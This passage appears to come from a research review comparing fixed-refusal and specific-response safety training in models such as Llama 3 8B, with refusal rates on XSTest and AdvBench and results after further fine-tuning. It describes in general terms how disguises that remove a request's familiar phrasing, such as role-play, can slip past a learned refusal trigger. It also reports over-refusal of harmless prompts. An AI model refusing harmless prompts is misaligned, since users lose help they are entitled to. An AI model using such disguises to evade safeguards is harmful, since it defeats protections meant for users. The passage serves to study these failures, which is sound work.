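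A model that gives a fixed refusal can still learn when to give it. After this kind of training, Llama 3 8B refused 76.0% of the harmful prompts in XSTest and 9.2% of the harmless ones, though its refusals were always worded much the same.

This predicts that a model can still produce a refusal when it fails on an unfamiliar prompt, since it can produce the same sentence after any prompt. The failure would lie in the trigger, the set of features that causes the model to refuse. If those features include the phrasing of the training requests, a disguise that removes that phrasing should lead to an ordinary helpful answer, and a harmless prompt that contains it should lead to a refusal. Repairs should be quick, because they only need to widen the trigger. This is consistent with how few examples the repairs needed and how easily some of them increased over-refusal.

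Zhang and colleagues mainly studied whether safety survives later training, where the kind of response a model had learned made a large difference. After further training on school mathematics problems, the share of plain harmful requests that a model refused fell from 60.6% to 16.2% if it had learned fixed refusals, and from 67.7% to 34.2% if it had learned specific responses. Both rates fell even though the prompts had not become any less familiar.

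Their evidence on new prompts is more mixed. They trained three models on harmful requests from one dataset each and tested them on AdvBench. After training with fixed refusals, 24% to 49% of the answers were harmful, compared with 11% to 35% after training with specific responses. On XSTest, however, the two versions of Llama 3 8B refused nearly the same shares of harmful and harmless prompts, so specific responses had not made that model noticeably better at deciding which prompts to refuse.

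Repeated sampling would also be more informative if only specific responses counted as safe. One stock apology in 64 samples could be chance, but a response that identifies the harmful request behind a role-play and explains the danger is much less likely to be. If Wang and colleagues' best-of-64 results held up under this stricter count, they would be much stronger evidence that the model had understood the prompt all along.
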